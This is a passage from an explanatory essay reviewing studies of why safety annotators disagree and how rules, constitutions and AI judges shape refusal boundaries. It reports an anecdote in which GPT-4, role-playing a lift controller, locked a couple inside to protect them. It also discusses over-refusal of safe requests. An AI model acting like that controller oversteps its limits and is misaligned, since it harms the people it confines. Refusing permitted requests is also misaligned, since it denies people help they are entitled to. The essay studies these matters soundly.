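Black raters stand out with a high ratio because they see these images differently from everyone else. As the two middle columns show, their agreement with raters outside their group is the lowest in the table, while their agreement with one another is ordinary and lower than that among White raters.

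Younger Black raters were also more unanimous. The ratio was 1.385 for Black members of Gen Z (aged 18 to 27) and 1.295 for Black millennials (28 to 43), and both remained significant after the correction. For Black raters aged 44 and over it was 1.063, which wasn't significant. Some other combinations, such as South Asian women and White women, had ratios around 1.15 that were significant only before the correction.

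Even among Black raters, sharing an ethnicity raised agreement only modestly, from about 0.23 to 0.26, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. If ethnicity accounted for most of the disagreement, agreement within each group would be much closer to 1.

The scores also overstate how much people disagree about typical images, because the researchers favoured images that had divided an earlier set of raters trained in safety policy, or where those raters had disagreed with the person who submitted the image. That selection makes sense in a study of disagreement.

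### How much difference does a group make?

The follow-up paper, *Whose View of Safety?* by Rastogi, Teh and colleagues (2025), compares how severely groups scored the images. When asked how harmful an image was to them personally, a Black rater would give a higher score than a White rater roughly 57% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference. A woman would give a higher score than a man 55% of the time. For Gen Z against Gen X, the figure was 50.3%, which is statistically significant but too small to matter in practice. But age had been the clearest single factor in the chatbot conversations, so a company can't assume that a trait that matters for one kind of content will matter for another.

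The wording of the question also mattered. When the researchers asked how harmful *others* would find the image, the figure for Black and White raters fell from 57% to 53%, and the figure for women and men fell from 55% to 52%. A company could therefore narrow the measured differences between groups by asking annotators to predict offence instead of reporting their own reaction. Its data might then look more consistent even though the annotators' views hadn't changed.

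Small average differences can still change decisions about particular images. Rastogi and colleagues simulated a typical safety check 100 times. Each time, they drew five ratings from one group and five from everyone else, averaged each set, and compared the two verdicts. Of 450 images that involved possible bias or stereotypes, panels of South Asian, Latino or Black raters each tended to flag 24 to 28 that other panels passed. That is about 6% of the images, which came from a set the researchers had chosen to be contentious.

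For *PluriHarms*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) asked 100 people to score the harmfulness of 150 requests, rather than answers, from 0 to 100. Judging requests is closer to what a model does when it decides whether to refuse. People disagreed, for example, about a request for the objects that the academic literature most often mentions in cases of self-harm. People who had experienced more abuse online gave higher scores, while men, liberals and people with more education gave lower ones.

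Together, the raters' traits explained only about 2% of the variation in scores, or 7% when the analysis included combinations of traits. Features of the requests, such as whether they involved harm to children, explained 27%. The traits included questionnaire answers about values, morality and empathy, so crude demographic categories aren't the only reason the raters' traits explained so little.

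This is partly because the requests ranged from harmless to appalling, and almost everyone scores an appalling request higher than a harmless one. Raters' traits might explain a larger share of the variation if the requests were all borderline. Still, these results suggest that a company's choice of requests would affect its ratings much more than its choice of raters.

### Trained raters and everyone else

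Companies also use specialists who know their safety policies, and these specialists can be stricter or more lenient than the public. In DICES, a Google safety expert and the majority of ordinary raters disagreed about 34% of the conversations. The expert said unsafe and the majority said safe in 30% of all conversations, and the reverse was true in only 4%. With the images, the specialists were often more lenient. For about a quarter of the images, most specialists said safe while the mixed group of raters said unsafe. The two groups disagreed most about images involving bias.

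Some of this leniency comes from how Rastogi and colleagues chose the 1,000 images. In 366 cases, no specialist had rated the image unsafe, but the researchers included it because the person who submitted it disagreed. The researchers also had no demographic information about the specialists, so they couldn't tell whether the specialists' training or backgrounds made the difference.

### Comparisons between countries

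The comparison covering the most countries uses social media comments, not AI answers. Prabhakaran and colleagues analysed how 4,309 people in 21 countries rated the offensiveness of 4,554 comments. Raters in sub-Saharan Africa, North America and Western Europe agreed with one another more than with people elsewhere. The ratios of agreement within the region to agreement with outsiders were 1.361, 1.307 and 1.222 respectively, and all three results held after the correction. In what the researchers call the "Sinosphere", meaning China and culturally related countries, the ratio was 1.002, so people agreed with outsiders about as much as with one another.

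The highest ratio in the data, 2.225, is for people over 50 in the Sinosphere. It comes from dividing their agreement with one another, 0.137, by their agreement with outsiders, 0.061. The first score is low and the second is close to zero. A ratio can be large just because its denominator is small, so it helps to look at both scores as well as the ratio.

*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) compared preferences for AI answers across five countries. The polling company YouGov recruited 15,000 people, representative of the populations of the US, France, Italy, Brazil and India. For each prompt, they chose the answer they liked best from four, some of which leaned towards traditional values and others towards secular ones. Preferences varied widely within all five countries. Participants weren't judging safety, but the result suggests that a handful of annotators from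 Brazil can't be assumed to represent the country's views.

*Exploring Human Perceptions of AI Responses* (2025) is more directly about safety. Its 57 participants compared answers that developers had modified to reduce risks with unmodified answers, and preferred the safer version 66.8% of the time. Neither location nor language made a statistically significant difference, but with so few people, the study could easily have missed a moderate difference.

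### Guessing how another group would rate

If groups judge answers differently, a company could hire annotators from every group, which is expensive, or ask its current annotators to guess how people in other groups would rate the answers. Researchers call the second approach vicarious rating. For example, a Republican might rate a comment once for herself and once as she thinks a Democrat would.

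In *Rater Cohesion and Quality from a Vicarious Perspective*, Pandita, Weerasooriya and colleagues (2024) tested how well people guess what would offend members of other political groups, using 2,338 YouTube comments on videos from CNN, Fox News and MSNBC. They compared the guessing group's majority answer with the other group's actual majority view, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Independents scored 0.354 when guessing for Republicans, while Democrats scored 0.247. Independents were also slightly better than Republicans at guessing for Democrats, by 0.353 to 0.330.

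Pandita and colleagues suggest that independents could stand in for supporters of both parties when money is short, but the evidence for this is weak. Even the best guesses were far from accurate. When the researchers removed raters who seemed unreliable and repeated their analysis of people's own ratings, seven results stopped being significant and seven others became significant, about as many as they would expect from chance.

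Better guessing may not help with insults coded so that only their targets and the people who use them recognise them. Someone who doesn't see the insult can't predict that it will offend. Pandita and colleagues make this point themselves, and advise against relying on stand-ins where such language is likely.

### From ratings to refusals

These studies show that people's ratings differ systematically, but none measured whether the differences change what a model refuses. The researchers collected opinions about fixed sets of conversations, images and requests. They didn't train one model on White men's ratings and another on Black women's and compare the two models' refusals. Later experiments with US and German participants come closer by using people's ratings in training.

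A rater could also call a reply "unsafe" without wanting the chatbot to refuse. Someone who objected to the reply about the lynching tree might have wanted the chatbot to decline or to ask what the user meant, and DICES didn't record which.

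## Is the disagreement moral, or do raters read the task differently?

Suppose two raters read a reply that gives a user a dose range for MDMA, and only one marks it unsafe. They may disagree about whether adults should be free to take drugs. But one may have misread the instructions, or the instructions may not have mentioned doses, so each rater had to guess. The ratings would be the same in all three cases.

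Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, a paper from Apple and Harvard, separate these sources of disagreement because each calls for a different remedy:

- An operational failure is a mistake about the task, as when a rater judges the user's question instead of the model's reply. Better training and quality checks should reduce such mistakes.
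- Policy ambiguity means that the rules allow more than one reading. A ban on "offensive language", for example, leaves open whether a history lesson may quote a slur. The remedy is to rewrite the rule.
- Value pluralism means that raters understand the task and still disagree, because they hold different values. Training and redrafting won't settle this, so the company has to decide whose view to follow or how to accommodate several.

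A company can do harm if it misjudges why raters disagree. A company that treats a moral disagreement as a mistake will retrain or drop the raters who hold the less common view. If it treats a mistake as a moral view, it will give weight to an opinion nobody holds.

Oesterling and colleagues acknowledge that the categories overlap. They give the example of a principle that asks for outputs that encourage "freedom, equality, and a sense of brotherhood". Making that principle more precise requires choosing between different ideas of freedom, which reveals a disagreement about values that the vague wording had hidden.

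*Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of research on annotator disagreement, also lists ambiguous text and random variation as causes. Raters also differ in taste, which is neither a mistake nor a moral view.

Raters often disagree because their tastes differ. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) studied two collections of ratings, MultiPref and HelpSteer2, in which several people compared the same pairs of AI answers. Raters disagreed about which answer was better in 39% of the MultiPref pairs and 24% of the HelpSteer2 pairs. The researchers read small samples of these disagreements and recorded the likely causes, often more than one per case. Length was the most common, playing a part in 38% of the MultiPref cases and 44% of the HelpSteer2 cases. Errors in the answers, which some raters may have missed or thought unimportant, played a part in 14% and 24%.

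One answer complied and the other refused in only 5% of the MultiPref disagreements. In 20%, both answers refused in some way and the raters disagreed about which refusal was better. People who agree that a model should decline may still disagree about how it should do so, which is a matter for the behaviour policy. These shares depend heavily on the prompts, and none of the HelpSteer2 disagreements were between two refusals.

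### Working out a rater's rules from the ratings

Zhang and colleagues had to guess raters' reasons. Asking raters to explain every decision would be expensive, and psychologists have long known that people often misreport why they decided something. Oesterling and colleagues instead infer each rater's rules from the labels the rater has already given. They call the result an Annotator Policy Model and build it in four steps.

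1. **List the concepts that might matter.** The researchers had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, pick out safety-related words and phrases from BeaverTails, a collection of prompts and AI replies. They merged similar ones (bullets and gunpowder became "ammunition") and ended up with 483 concepts.
2. **Record which concepts each text contains.** Each concept gets a 1 if it is present and a 0 if not, and a typical text contains about ten. The concepts describe what a text mentions and leave open whether the mention is harmful.
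3. **Fit a simple model to one rater's labels.** One version adds up evidence: score = b + w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + w₄₈₃c₄₈₃. Each c is the 1 or 0 for a concept, each w is the weight that this rater seems to give it, and a high enough score means "unsafe". The other version is a list of rules, such as "unsafe if the text mentions an illegal drug and a dosage, or a weapon and instructions". A text that meets any one rule is unsafe.
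4. **Compare two raters.** Because all the models use the same concepts, the researchers can subtract one rater's rules from another's and see what is left.

Both versions assume that a text is safe unless something in it counts against it. No weight can be negative, which prevents silly rules such as "safe because it mentions food" but also makes some reasonable views harder to represent. For example, if a rater accepts dose figures that come with a warning, the model can capture this only if someone has added a concept such as "gives no warning".

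The researchers first tried the method on two artificial raters, which they created by giving GPT-4o extra instructions. They told "Alice" to treat content about weapons as safe and "Bob" to treat content about drugs as safe. They then fitted a model to each rater's labels and compared the two models. The concepts only in Alice's model were all about drugs, and those only in Bob's were all about weapons, so the method had correctly recovered the difference between the raters.

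This test was easy because the difference was large and closely matched concepts on the list. Alice and Bob differed only because they had received different instructions, but two people with the same instructions and different morals could produce the same pattern of labels as Alice and Bob did. The method can therefore show where two raters disagree, but not which of the three sources is responsible.

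The fitted models are also incomplete. For five ordinary AI raters, they correctly predicted 71% to 83% of new labels on the drugs and weapons part of BeaverTails, and 74% to 80% on a second collection, WildGuardMix. On WildGuardMix, the list-of-rules version identified only 48% to 62% of the replies that the raters had called unsafe, but its overall accuracy was higher because it was usually right about the safe ones.

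In a further test, the researchers had GPT-4o edit unsafe texts to remove the concepts that, according to the fitted model, had led to the label. The AI rater and its fitted model gave most of the edited texts the same label, which suggests that many of the concepts influenced the labels.

### What human raters objected to

Oesterling and colleagues then studied human raters, using 350 DICES conversations that the same 123 people had all judged. Because the raters were judging the chatbot's reply, the researchers added concepts that describe what the user and the chatbot were each doing, such as "model: asks a follow-up question". They compared each rater's rules with rules fitted to safety experts' labels and found three patterns among raters who were stricter than the experts.

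Some raters marked a conversation unsafe because the user had written something harmful, even when the chatbot replied safely. Others objected when the chatbot changed the subject instead of refusing or correcting the user. Some objected to the chatbot's follow-up questions, which could encourage the user to continue with a harmful topic.

The researchers class the first pattern as an operational failure and the other two as policy ambiguity, because the instructions didn't specify whether changing the subject or asking a question was acceptable. They don't estimate how much of the disagreement each pattern explains. The patterns could affect how a model refuses, since training on the second group's ratings would probably produce a model that refuses more openly, while training on the third group's would probably produce one that ends the conversation sooner.

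It isn't always clear whether a disagreement is moral or comes from reading the task differently. *Just a strange pic* (Wang, Díaz and colleagues, 2025) reports that people rating AI-generated images also judged the user's prompt, despite instructions to focus on the image. One wrote that the image wasn't harmful "but the prompt definitely is". This rater understood the difference between the two, so not everyone who comments on the prompt is confused about the task.

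A rater who thinks a chatbot should never let a racist remark pass might object to the chatbot changing the subject, however clear the rules were. Researchers can test whether a disagreement comes from unclear rules by clarifying them and asking people to rate again. If the disagreement disappears, it was probably due to ambiguity.

For *Disentangling Perceptions of Offensiveness* (2023), Davani, Díaz and colleagues collected the 21-country ratings of social media comments that the GRASP researchers analysed. They gave half of the participants a definition of "extremely offensive language" and gave the other half none. Regional differences were smaller among participants who had the definition. The F statistic, which compares the variation between regions with the variation within them, was 15.22 with the definition and 18.95 without it. Unclear instructions may therefore explain some of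 the regional differences, but significant differences remained even with the definition. The definition included vague terms such as "strongly impolite", so a better one might have reduced the differences further.

### Rules that a majority vote would erase

Annotator Policy Models can also describe groups. Oesterling and colleagues took the majority label within each demographic group in DICES, fitted a model to those labels, and looked for rules that one group had and another lacked.

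In one conversation, a user argued that the Earth is flat and surrounded by a wall of ice. The chatbot replied warmly about the wonders of nature and asked whether the user had seen Mount Everest. Most millennials called the reply unsafe, while older raters tended to accept it. The millennials' model had a rule covering conversations in which a user presents a false claim as true and the chatbot responds with kindness and empathy, then changes the subject.

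Some rules are less convincing. One rule, specific to raters with a college degree, picked out a conversation in which the chatbot suggested tea for a cough. But the rule's conditions include coordinated misinformation and a chatbot that refuses to answer, which fit that conversation poorly. With only 350 conversations and many concepts to choose from, some rules may match a group's labels by coincidence.

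To check whether such rules explain real disagreements, the researchers calculate what they call the unique rule contribution. For two groups, A and B, it is a fraction:

- The bottom is the number of conversations that A calls unsafe and B calls safe.
- The top is how many of those meet a rule that only A has, and no rule that both groups share.

Suppose millennials call 40 conversations unsafe that older raters call safe. If 26 of those conversations meet a rule found only among millennials, and none of the shared rules, the unique rule contribution is 26 / 40 = 0.65. The score ranges from 0, when the millennials' own rules explain none of these disagreements, to 1, when they explain all of them.

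The formula counts only conversations that A calls unsafe and B calls safe, so the score doesn't fall if the rule also applies to many conversations that both groups consider safe. A high score therefore shows that a group's rules cover its disagreements, but not that they apply only to those disagreements. A low score can also be misleading, as when White raters scored low against some other groups, often because their "unique" rules were another way of describing conversations that both groups had called unsafe.

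The researchers also compared each group's model with one fitted to the majority vote of all raters. Most groups had rules that picked out conversations the group considered unsafe but the majority considered safe. A company that trained only on the majority label would lose these objections. The rules captured less of the disagreement for women, White raters, Gen Z and people with a college degree. These were the largest groups in their categories, so their views had more influence on the majority vote.

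Oesterling and colleagues suggest adding the smaller groups' rules to the majority's, so that the combined model flags anything any group considers harmful. This could only make the standard stricter, because every rule in these models counts towards "unsafe". A group that finds the majority too cautious would gain nothing from it, and a chatbot trained on the combined rules would probably refuse more often.

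The researchers also warn against reading the results causally. They don't claim that being a millennial makes anyone object to kindness towards flat-earthers, and they say no one should use group rules to predict an individual's decisions. Their models show who disagrees about what, "but not why". To learn whether a rule reflects values, experience or a different estimate of the risk, researchers would have to ask people more about themselves.

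### Moral views and judgments of offence

Davani and colleagues asked participants about their moral views, using a questionnaire based on moral foundations theory, which holds that people's moral judgments draw on a few basic concerns. Its 36 statements covered six of these concerns: care (protecting others from harm), equality, proportionality (rewarding people according to what they contribute), loyalty, authority and purity (avoiding physical or spiritual degradation). Each participant received a score from 1 to 5 for each concern.

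People who placed more value on care and purity tended to find comments more offensive. A person who scored one point above their country's average on care gave ratings 0.14 points higher on a five-point scale, compared with 0.05 points higher for purity. These effects are small. Average ratings in the Arab countries, the strictest region, were about 0.4 points higher than in the most lenient regions.

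The researchers also tested whether moral concerns explain part of the regional differences in how offensive people found the comments. People's moral scores also differed by region, and the scores for care or purity accounted for a statistically significant part of the regional differences in ratings. This fits the idea that culture shapes people's moral concerns, which then shape their ratings. But the researchers measured everything at about the same time, so they can't rule out that something else, such as religious upbringing, influenced both the moral concerns and the ratings.

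Davani and colleagues emphasise that individuals' deviations from their country's average moral score had a significant effect on ratings, whereas the average itself did not. The average may still matter. For care, its estimated effect was 0.27, larger than that of individual deviations, but with only 21 countries the estimate was too imprecise to be significant.

Lo, Araque and colleagues (2025) compare understanding a text and judging it more directly in *That is Unacceptable*. They asked 57 activists, researchers and students about YouTube comments on six controversial celebrities. The raters first decided whether a comment attacked the celebrity, defended them or was neutral, then scored how unacceptable it was from 1 to 4. Agreement beyond chance was 0.501 on the comment's stance but only 0.222 on how unacceptable it was. The comparison is rough because the two questions had different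 answer scales, but it suggests that misunderstanding explained only part of the disagreement.

The same raters completed a moral foundations questionnaire, and the researchers sorted them into two clusters. The smaller cluster, of 16 people, gave more weight to loyalty, authority and purity. Both clusters gave the same average unacceptability score, 2.03, but they differed about particular celebrities. The smaller cluster was stricter about comments on Ellen DeGeneres, a television host whose staff accused her of running a toxic workplace (2.27 against the larger cluster's 2.05), and more lenient about comments on Andrew Tate, an influencer accused of sexual assault (1.66 against 1.78). A company that compared only the averages would have concluded that the raters' moral views made no difference.

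Li and colleagues found a similar pattern in a study that covered 150 requests to AI models and included questionnaires about values and morality. People who put more weight on power and authority, relative to kindness and concern for everyone, reacted more strongly to sexual content and less strongly to harm to children. The effects were small, but they suggest that moral views may have more influence on which requests a person wants a model to refuse than on how many.

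Raters also bring up morality without being asked. Participants in Wang and colleagues' study left 5,372 optional comments on 1,000 AI-generated images. The researchers used GPT-4o to label moral sentiment, which it found in 24.4% of the comments but only 7.0% of the prompts that produced the images. It found none in the task instructions, which had encouraged raters to be neutral.

Moral sentiment appeared in 24.4% of comments and 7.0% of prompts, but we would expect some gap because comments explain a judgment, while a prompt such as "A secretary sitting on the table" describes a picture. Raters also chose when to comment, and a third of them never did. The comments do show that some raters used moral reasoning in a task that was meant to be neutral. But three-quarters of the comments contained no moral sentiment, and some were about confusing pictures or distorted faces.

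When comments expressed concerns about care or purity, harm ratings were higher and raters agreed less. This is consistent with moral concerns causing some of the disagreement. But the ratings may also have influenced the comments, because people who already consider an image harmful have more reason to write about it in moral terms.

### How much do demographics explain?

Companies usually know more about their annotators' age and gender than about their morals. In *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment*, Saakyan, Rastogi and Aroyo (2026) fitted multilevel models to eight datasets, including DICES, which Homan and colleagues had analysed with a similar model. They measured how much of the variation in raters' strictness disappeared when they added age, gender and, where available, ethnicity to the models.

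On average, these traits explained only 5.25% of the differences in strictness. Grouping countries into cultural zones, based on an international survey of values, reduced the variation by 5.08%. Even a grouping based on values explained little when everyone from the same country was assigned to the same zone.

Davani and colleagues' results support the same conclusion. Individual differences accounted for 39.5% of the variation in how offensive people found the comments, while country accounted for 2.9% and region for 0.7%.

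*Assessing the Reliability of LLMs Annotations in the Context of Demographic Bias* (Mohammadi, Shahedi and colleagues, 2025) reports that demographics account for 8% of the variation in labels from about 650 people who judged whether tweets were sexist. By the paper's own numbers, however, the 8% is the statistical model's allowance for chance, which doesn't include demographics. The model attributes a variance of 33.72 to differences between tweets, 5.54 to differences between individual annotators and 0.30 to language. Models of this type also include a fixed amount for chance, π²/3 or about 3.29, which is 7.7% of the total variance of 42.85.

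The same numbers imply that tweets account for about 79% of the variation and individual annotators for about 13%, after allowing for their demographic traits. Gender and age made no significant difference, even though the subject was sexism. Some other traits did. For example, Latino annotators' odds of calling a tweet sexist were less than half those of White annotators.

Raters' demographic traits may be especially weak predictors of how they judge the safety of AI replies. Xu, Derricks and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives*, used demographic traits to predict ratings in five datasets. The largest effect of any trait was 0.56 in the DICES safety ratings, compared with 1.35 for offensiveness, 1.43 for politeness and 2.06 for toxicity. The comparison is crude because effect size depends on the rating scale, and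 one small, unusual group can produce the largest value.

Demographics can matter even when their average effect is small. Saakyan and colleagues estimate that about 10% of the items in their datasets are considered unsafe by people from some cultural backgrounds but would probably be labelled safe if the raters lacked cultural diversity.

### The ecological fallacy

Even a real difference between groups is weak evidence about any one member's view. Assuming otherwise is called the ecological fallacy. Suppose 60 out of 100 women and 40 out of 100 men think a chatbot should refuse to give drug doses. Someone who guessed each person's view from their gender would be wrong about 40 of the women and 40 of the men. They would be right 60% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss.

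Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues (2023), in *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation*, tested whether demographics help to predict individual ratings. They trained a model on labels for online comments from 5,002 Americans, who each gave about 22 labels. One version also used the annotators' groups, such as their gender or age, and another used the same groups with people shuffled between them at random. The real groups gave no significant improvement over the shuffled ones. For women, the model scored 62.25 out of 100 with the real groups and 62.41 with the random ones.

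Group information may still help when a company knows nothing else about a person. But once the model had seen how someone rated 20 or so comments, knowing that person's gender added nothing detectable. *Beyond Demographics* (Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues, 2025), a later study with larger models and five rating tasks, similarly found that models improved with training mainly because they learned the habits of individual annotators, and that they learned little about demographic patterns.

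A demographically balanced group of annotators may therefore not be morally balanced. If a company recruited five women and five men at random from a large population with the views described above, on average five of the ten would favour refusal. But about 33% of such panels would split seven to three or more unevenly, either way. If the company ignored gender and recruited ten people at random, the figure would be 34%. Balancing the panel by gender would barely improve its moral balance, even with a gap of 20 percentage points between women and men.

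Annotators aren't recruited at random, and people who strongly object to violent or sexual material may be less likely to apply for a job that involves reading it. A company could then balance its annotators by gender and age and still have hardly any with strict views about such material.

A questionnaire about candidates' values might not be enough to help a company recruit a morally mixed panel. Li and colleagues' questionnaires explained little of the variation in people's scores, and Lo and colleagues' moral clusters differed only on particular cases. Asking candidates about requests near the refusal boundary, such as the question about MDMA, would probably be more informative. OpenAI used a somewhat similar test to find InstructGPT annotators who agreed with its researchers. Such a test could also help a company recruit people who disagree, provided the company checked that they had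 understood the task.

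## How much is left to judgment once rules are written, or when an AI does the rating?

Recruiting raters for their moral views is difficult. A company might try to avoid it by writing rules so detailed that every rater would reach the same verdict, or by having a model apply the rules instead of people. Both methods can reduce the influence of individual annotators, but neither removes moral judgment. Detailed rules shift more of that judgment to the people who write them, and AI raters have their own moral leanings, including some that nobody chose.

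### Annotators as judges

Legal philosophers have long debated how much freedom judges have when the law doesn't settle a case. In *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025) compare annotators to such judges, using "discretion" to mean annotators' freedom to decide which of two answers is better or safer. They borrow the philosopher Ronald Dworkin's distinction between rules, which either apply to a case or don't, and principles, which have weight. Much of what developers write about safety consists of principles, and someone has to balance a principle such as respect for privacy against the others.

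An annotator's discretion is also harder to control than a judge's. Legal precedents build up slowly enough for others to review and correct them. An annotator makes many small choices, and the data record which answer she preferred but not why. Training can then spread the effects of those choices across millions of conversations.

To measure discretion, Buyl and colleagues take two replies to the same request and ask which one each written principle favours. There are three possible results:

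- Consensus: at least one principle favours a reply, and none favours the other. The principles settle the matter.
- Conflict: at least two principles favour different replies, so the annotator has to decide which principle wins.
- Indifference: no principle favours either reply, so the annotator can choose freely.

Suppose one reply to the MDMA question gives a dose range and the other declines. A principle of helpfulness favours the first reply and a principle against assisting illegal activity favours the second, so the two conflict. If both replies decline but one insults the user, both principles probably favour the same reply. If both decline in nearly the same words, the principles probably favour neither.

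The researchers then calculate how a rater uses this discretion. Arbitrariness is how often the rater goes against a consensus:

arbitrariness = P(rater prefers the other reply | the principles agree and the rater has a preference)

Supremacy is how often one principle, *c*, beats another, *d*:

supremacy of *c* over *d* = P(rater sides with *c* | *c* and *d* favour different replies and the rater has a preference)

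If harm avoidance and helpfulness conflict 50 times and a rater sides with harm avoidance 40 times, the supremacy of harm avoidance over helpfulness is 0.8. The researchers use these results to rank the principles, much as chess ratings use wins and losses to rank players. They give each principle a weight *w*, chosen so that, for principles *c* and *d*, 1 / (1 + e^−(w_c − w_d)) is as close as possible to the supremacy of *c* over *d*. A supremacy of 0.8 corresponds to a gap of about 1.4 between the two weights.

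The discrepancy between two raters is the share of pairs of principles they rank in opposite orders. It is 0% if their rankings are identical and 100% if one ranking is the reverse of the other.

### When annotators go against the principles

Buyl and colleagues applied these measures to two public collections of human ratings: the harmlessness part of hh-rlhf, an early Anthropic dataset, and PKU-SafeRLHF, from Peking University. Neither dataset includes a full list of the principles behind it, so they used 21 principles from a later Anthropic project. GPT-4o decided which reply, if either, each principle favoured.

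The principles conflicted in 15% to 20% of the pairs. When they agreed, the hh-rlhf annotators still chose the reply that the principles went against 28.9% of the time. In PKU-SafeRLHF, the figure was 14.0% when annotators judged which reply was safer, 20.0% when they judged which was more helpful, and 14.4% for their overall preference. Choosing at random would go against the consensus half the time.

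Calling all these choices "arbitrary" is too strong. The annotators hadn't seen the 21 principles, and Anthropic had largely told its workers to use their own idea of harm. An annotator could have had a good reason that wasn't on the list, such as a factual error in the reply that the principles favoured. Buyl and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-4o also used discretion as referee. When they tested GPT-4o as a rater, it went against the consensus less than 1% of the time, because its ratings were being compared with its own earlier judgments. The 28.9% is therefore a mixture of mistakes, values missing from the list and disagreements with GPT-4o.

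When principles conflicted, the hh-rlhf annotators tended to put rejecting conspiracy theories, racism and cruelty ahead of being helpful, being obedient or protecting free speech, though no principle won every time. This order partly reflects the task, since the annotators were comparing responses for harmlessness.

Changing the question people are asked can alter the priorities behind the ratings about as much as replacing the people with an AI. In PKU-SafeRLHF, the ranking of principles behind people's overall preferences differed by 32.1% from the ranking behind their safety judgments and by 25.1% from GPT-4o's ranking. The margins of error for the two figures overlap.

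Reward models learned the annotators' priorities fairly well. Two that the researchers trained on hh-rlhf had discrepancies of 14.3% and 20.5% with the human ranking. But two small chat models trained with these reward models had discrepancies of 71.2% and 43.9%, slightly higher than before that training. The researchers conclude that this kind of training may fail to pass on human discretion.

That conclusion needs caution, because the researchers asked the chat models to choose between replies and didn't examine replies the models wrote themselves. One of the two models, based on Llama 3, went against the consensus in 67% of the hh-rlhf cases, which is worse than chance, so it may just have been bad at comparing replies.

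### Constitutional AI

Anthropic introduced Constitutional AI in 2022 to train models on written principles with less human rating of harmful answers. The constitution was then a list of short principles, quite unlike the long document whose authors Anthropic named in 2026. He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025), in *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, describe how the method works. In the first phase, a model learns from corrections that a copy of it suggests:

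1. Developers start with a model that aims only to be helpful and will comply with harmful requests.
2. They collect its answers to such requests.
3. A copy of the model criticises each answer in the light of one principle, which the system picks at random.
4. The original model rewrites the answer to meet the criticism. The two models repeat this a fixed number of times, with a new principle each time.
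5. Developers train a new model on the rewritten answers, along with some ordinary helpful ones.

In the second phase, the new model writes pairs of answers, and a model judges which answer in each pair better follows a randomly chosen principle. These judgments replace annotators' preferences in reinforcement learning.

People choose the principles, but a model interprets them in each case. The principles are selected at random, and nobody ranks them when they conflict. If every principle has the same chance of selection, an idea that appears in five of them will affect five times as many judgments as an idea that appears in one. The person who compiles the list can therefore shift the refusal boundary by repeating a theme.

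Anthropic's researchers tried training a model on a single broad principle about doing what is good for humanity. They wrote that this "simply leaves the interpretation" to the AI, according to *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026). They presumed that the interpretation comes from pretraining, when a model learns to predict huge amounts of text before anyone teaches it how to behave.

He and colleagues show how unstable such interpretations can be with a conversation in which GPT-4 played the controller of a lift. It had to obey Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, which forbid a robot to injure people or let them come to harm through inaction. After learning of a lockdown during a deadly epidemic, GPT-4 locked a couple in the lift to keep them safe. When the user said some time had passed, it let them out under the same laws, reasoning that keeping them there might now do more harm than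 good.

### Five AI judges and 56 rules

He and colleagues also tested how consistently models interpret principles. They adapted 56 rules from an earlier constitution for Claude and had five open models judge whether replies in real chatbot conversations followed them. For 20 of the rules, at least one model disagreed with the others in more than half of the conversations. For two rules, one about universal equality and one about desiring only humanity's benefit, the share was more than 85%.

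These figures make the models look more divided than they were, because a conversation counted as a disagreement if even one model differed from the rest. If each model independently departed from the usual answer 13% of the time, all five would agree in only about half of the conversations (0.87⁵ ≈ 0.50).

The researchers had also made the rules harder to apply. The original constitution's rule was to choose whichever of two replies *better* supported freedom and equality, whereas the adapted rule required every reply to support them. It isn't clear, for example, whether a reply about a spreadsheet breaks the adapted rule by not mentioning equality.

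One of the five most disputed rules, which required replies to "demonstrate caution and conservative judgment", is directly relevant to refusals. If developers applied the same constitution using models that disagree about what caution requires, they could get different refusal boundaries.

The researchers measured disagreement with entropy, H = −Σ p log p, where each *p* is the share of judges who gave a particular answer. With base-2 logarithms and yes-or-no answers, entropy is 0 when all five judges agree, 0.72 when they split four to one and 0.97 when they split three to two.

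The researchers then told the models how to interpret the rules, using 12 strategies adapted from legal practice. For example, a narrow strategy keeps close to a rule's wording, and a broad one follows its purpose. For each of the five most disputed rules, entropy was at or near its highest when the models had no such guidance. Many strategies helped with a rule against making assumptions about the user, but only a few helped with the rule about humanity's benefit.

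More consistent judgments aren't necessarily more neutral. Without guidance, the five models generally read rules broadly, but most read one against toxicity, racism and sexism narrowly. On the MDMA question, a narrow reading of "avoid harm" might cover only injuries that the reply would directly cause, while a broad one might also cover making drug use seem normal. Telling every model to read the rule broadly could make them agree to refuse, but that result would reflect the choice of whoever gave the instruction.

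### Turning a policy into yes-or-no questions

OpenAI's rule-based rewards, which Mu and colleagues described in 2024, leave the AI rater much less to interpret. The researchers split the company's policy into small yes-or-no statements, called propositions, and used them to reward or penalise replies during training.

1. A grading model estimates the probability that each proposition is true of a reply. Examples are "contains a short apology", "expresses an unambiguous statement of inability to comply" and "contains judgmental language".
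2. Ranking rules combine the propositions. If a request calls for a hard refusal, the ideal reply refuses without judging the user, a judgmental refusal ranks lower, and a reply that complies ranks lowest. If the request is safe, a helpful answer ranks highest and a refusal is unacceptable.
3. The researchers calculate how much each proposition should count, so that replies with a better rank earn a higher reward. The formula is total reward = R + w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + … + w_Nφ_N. R is the score from an ordinary reward model trained on helpfulness, each φ is mostly a probability from the grading model, and each *w* is the weight of that probability.
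4. Reinforcement learning moves the main model towards replies with a high total reward.

Rule-based rewards make some mistakes easier to correct. To correct the annotators' preference for a US suicide hotline, the researchers might have had to relabel the data or collect more. With rules, they could add a proposition about whether a hotline number works in the user's country. But they would first have to notice the problem, and someone who had only lived in the US might not.

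Mu and colleagues compared three models. The first was trained only on helpfulness ratings, the second also used human safety ratings, and the third replaced those safety ratings with rule-based rewards. Researchers on the team then judged the replies without knowing which model had written them.

| Training | Avoided unsafe content | Didn't refuse safe requests | F1 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness ratings only | 93.6% | 98.1% | 95.8 |
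| With human safety ratings | 100.0% | 84.7% | 91.7 |
| With rule-based rewards | 97.3% | 97.0% | 97.1 |

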